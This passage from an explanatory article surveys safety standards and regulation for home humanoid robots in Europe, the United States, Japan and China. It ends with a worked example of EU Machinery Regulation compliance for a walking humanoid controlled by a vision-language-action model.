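Neither of these projects fully covers a walking robot in a home. ISO 25785-1 deals with the most obvious danger, that the robot will fall over, but it excludes household use and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. ISO 13482 does cover the home, and its 2024 draft addresses instability during travel, while carrying loads and after a collision. But the draft's clause on stability control is short, and begins on the same page as three other clauses.

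The 2025 proposal for ISO 25785-1, which the British trade association MTA circulated for comment, argued that existing industrial standards did not address the hazards of self-balancing robots. These hazards are probably worse in a home, where a robot may fall on a child or someone with a walking frame. ISO is nevertheless writing the dedicated standard first for factories, where the humanoids already in use work and employers can train people to keep their distance.

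ISO 26264-1 could support the second view, because good records would help an assessor check whether the training data included people lying on the floor. The records would not show how often the finished robot misses such people, and the guidance on that question, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is also unfinished.

### The United States, Japan and China

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation for home robots. A manufacturer can have its robot tested to UL 3300, a voluntary safety standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. A retailer or insurer may still insist on it. Peggy Johnson, who heads the humanoid manufacturer Agility Robotics, wants such standards to stay voluntary and led by industry, according to Le Fil Robotique. Her company would benefit from lighter rules, but voluntary standards can change faster than laws.

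Japan still relies mainly on guidance, as it did in 2007. The July 2026 guide from its AI Safety Institute covers a robot's judgement more fully than the European regulation does, but sets no pass/fail thresholds.

China's humanoid industry has paid particular attention to companionship. In July 2026, two industry bodies issued an initiative on emotional companion robots that called for "technology for good", China Daily reported. UBTech responded to ethical concerns by saying that its robots were "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". The initiative addresses a harm that force limits and stop functions cannot prevent, but it is an appeal to the industry, so customers can enforce little of it.

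### A home humanoid in February 2027

Suppose a company wants to sell a 65-kilogram walking humanoid in Europe in February 2027. A vision-language-action model controls the robot as it does chores, and a separate neural network, which no longer learns, stops it when someone comes too close.

The company first has to find out whether its robot counts as machinery. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under European law on low-voltage or radio equipment, but it does not define "household appliance". A wireless robot that loads the dishwasher could plausibly be one. An annex in ISO's draft links its requirements for service robots to the regulation, which suggests the drafters expected at least some of these robots to be machinery. A cautious company would prepare to comply with the regulation and record its reasons for doing so.

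| What the company has to show | Main document |
|---|---|
| It has looked for hazards, including foreseeable misuse and the effects of planned updates, and reduced the risks | Risk assessment |
| The robot keeps to its defined tasks and rooms | Design description and test results |
| A fall or power failure is as harmless as the state of the art allows | Calculations and fall tests |
| The person detector works reliably | Assessment by a notified body, on the broad reading of "self-evolving" |
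| The robot can record safety decisions for a year, and new versions of its safety software for five | Description and test of the logs |
| Owners can use the robot safely | Instructions, with the essential safety information on paper |
| The company takes responsibility for compliance | EU declaration of conformity, with the CE marking on the robot |

The company must keep its technical documentation for at least ten years. An authority can request the source code or programming logic if it needs them to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as text that humans can understand, a definition that hardly fits the billions of numbers in a neural network.

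The notified body can assess the person detector by examining a sample design, approving the company's whole quality system, or checking every robot. If the company plans to retrain the network often, approval of the quality system would probably suit it best. No finished standard states how many people the detector may miss, so the company will have to justify a limit to the notified body, most likely in a safety case.

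The vision-language-action model needs no such approval. The company can assess it alone, even though the model's output determines whether the robot picks up a knife. If a national authority later finds that the robot endangers people, it can order the company to withdraw or recall the robot, even if the robot meets every requirement.
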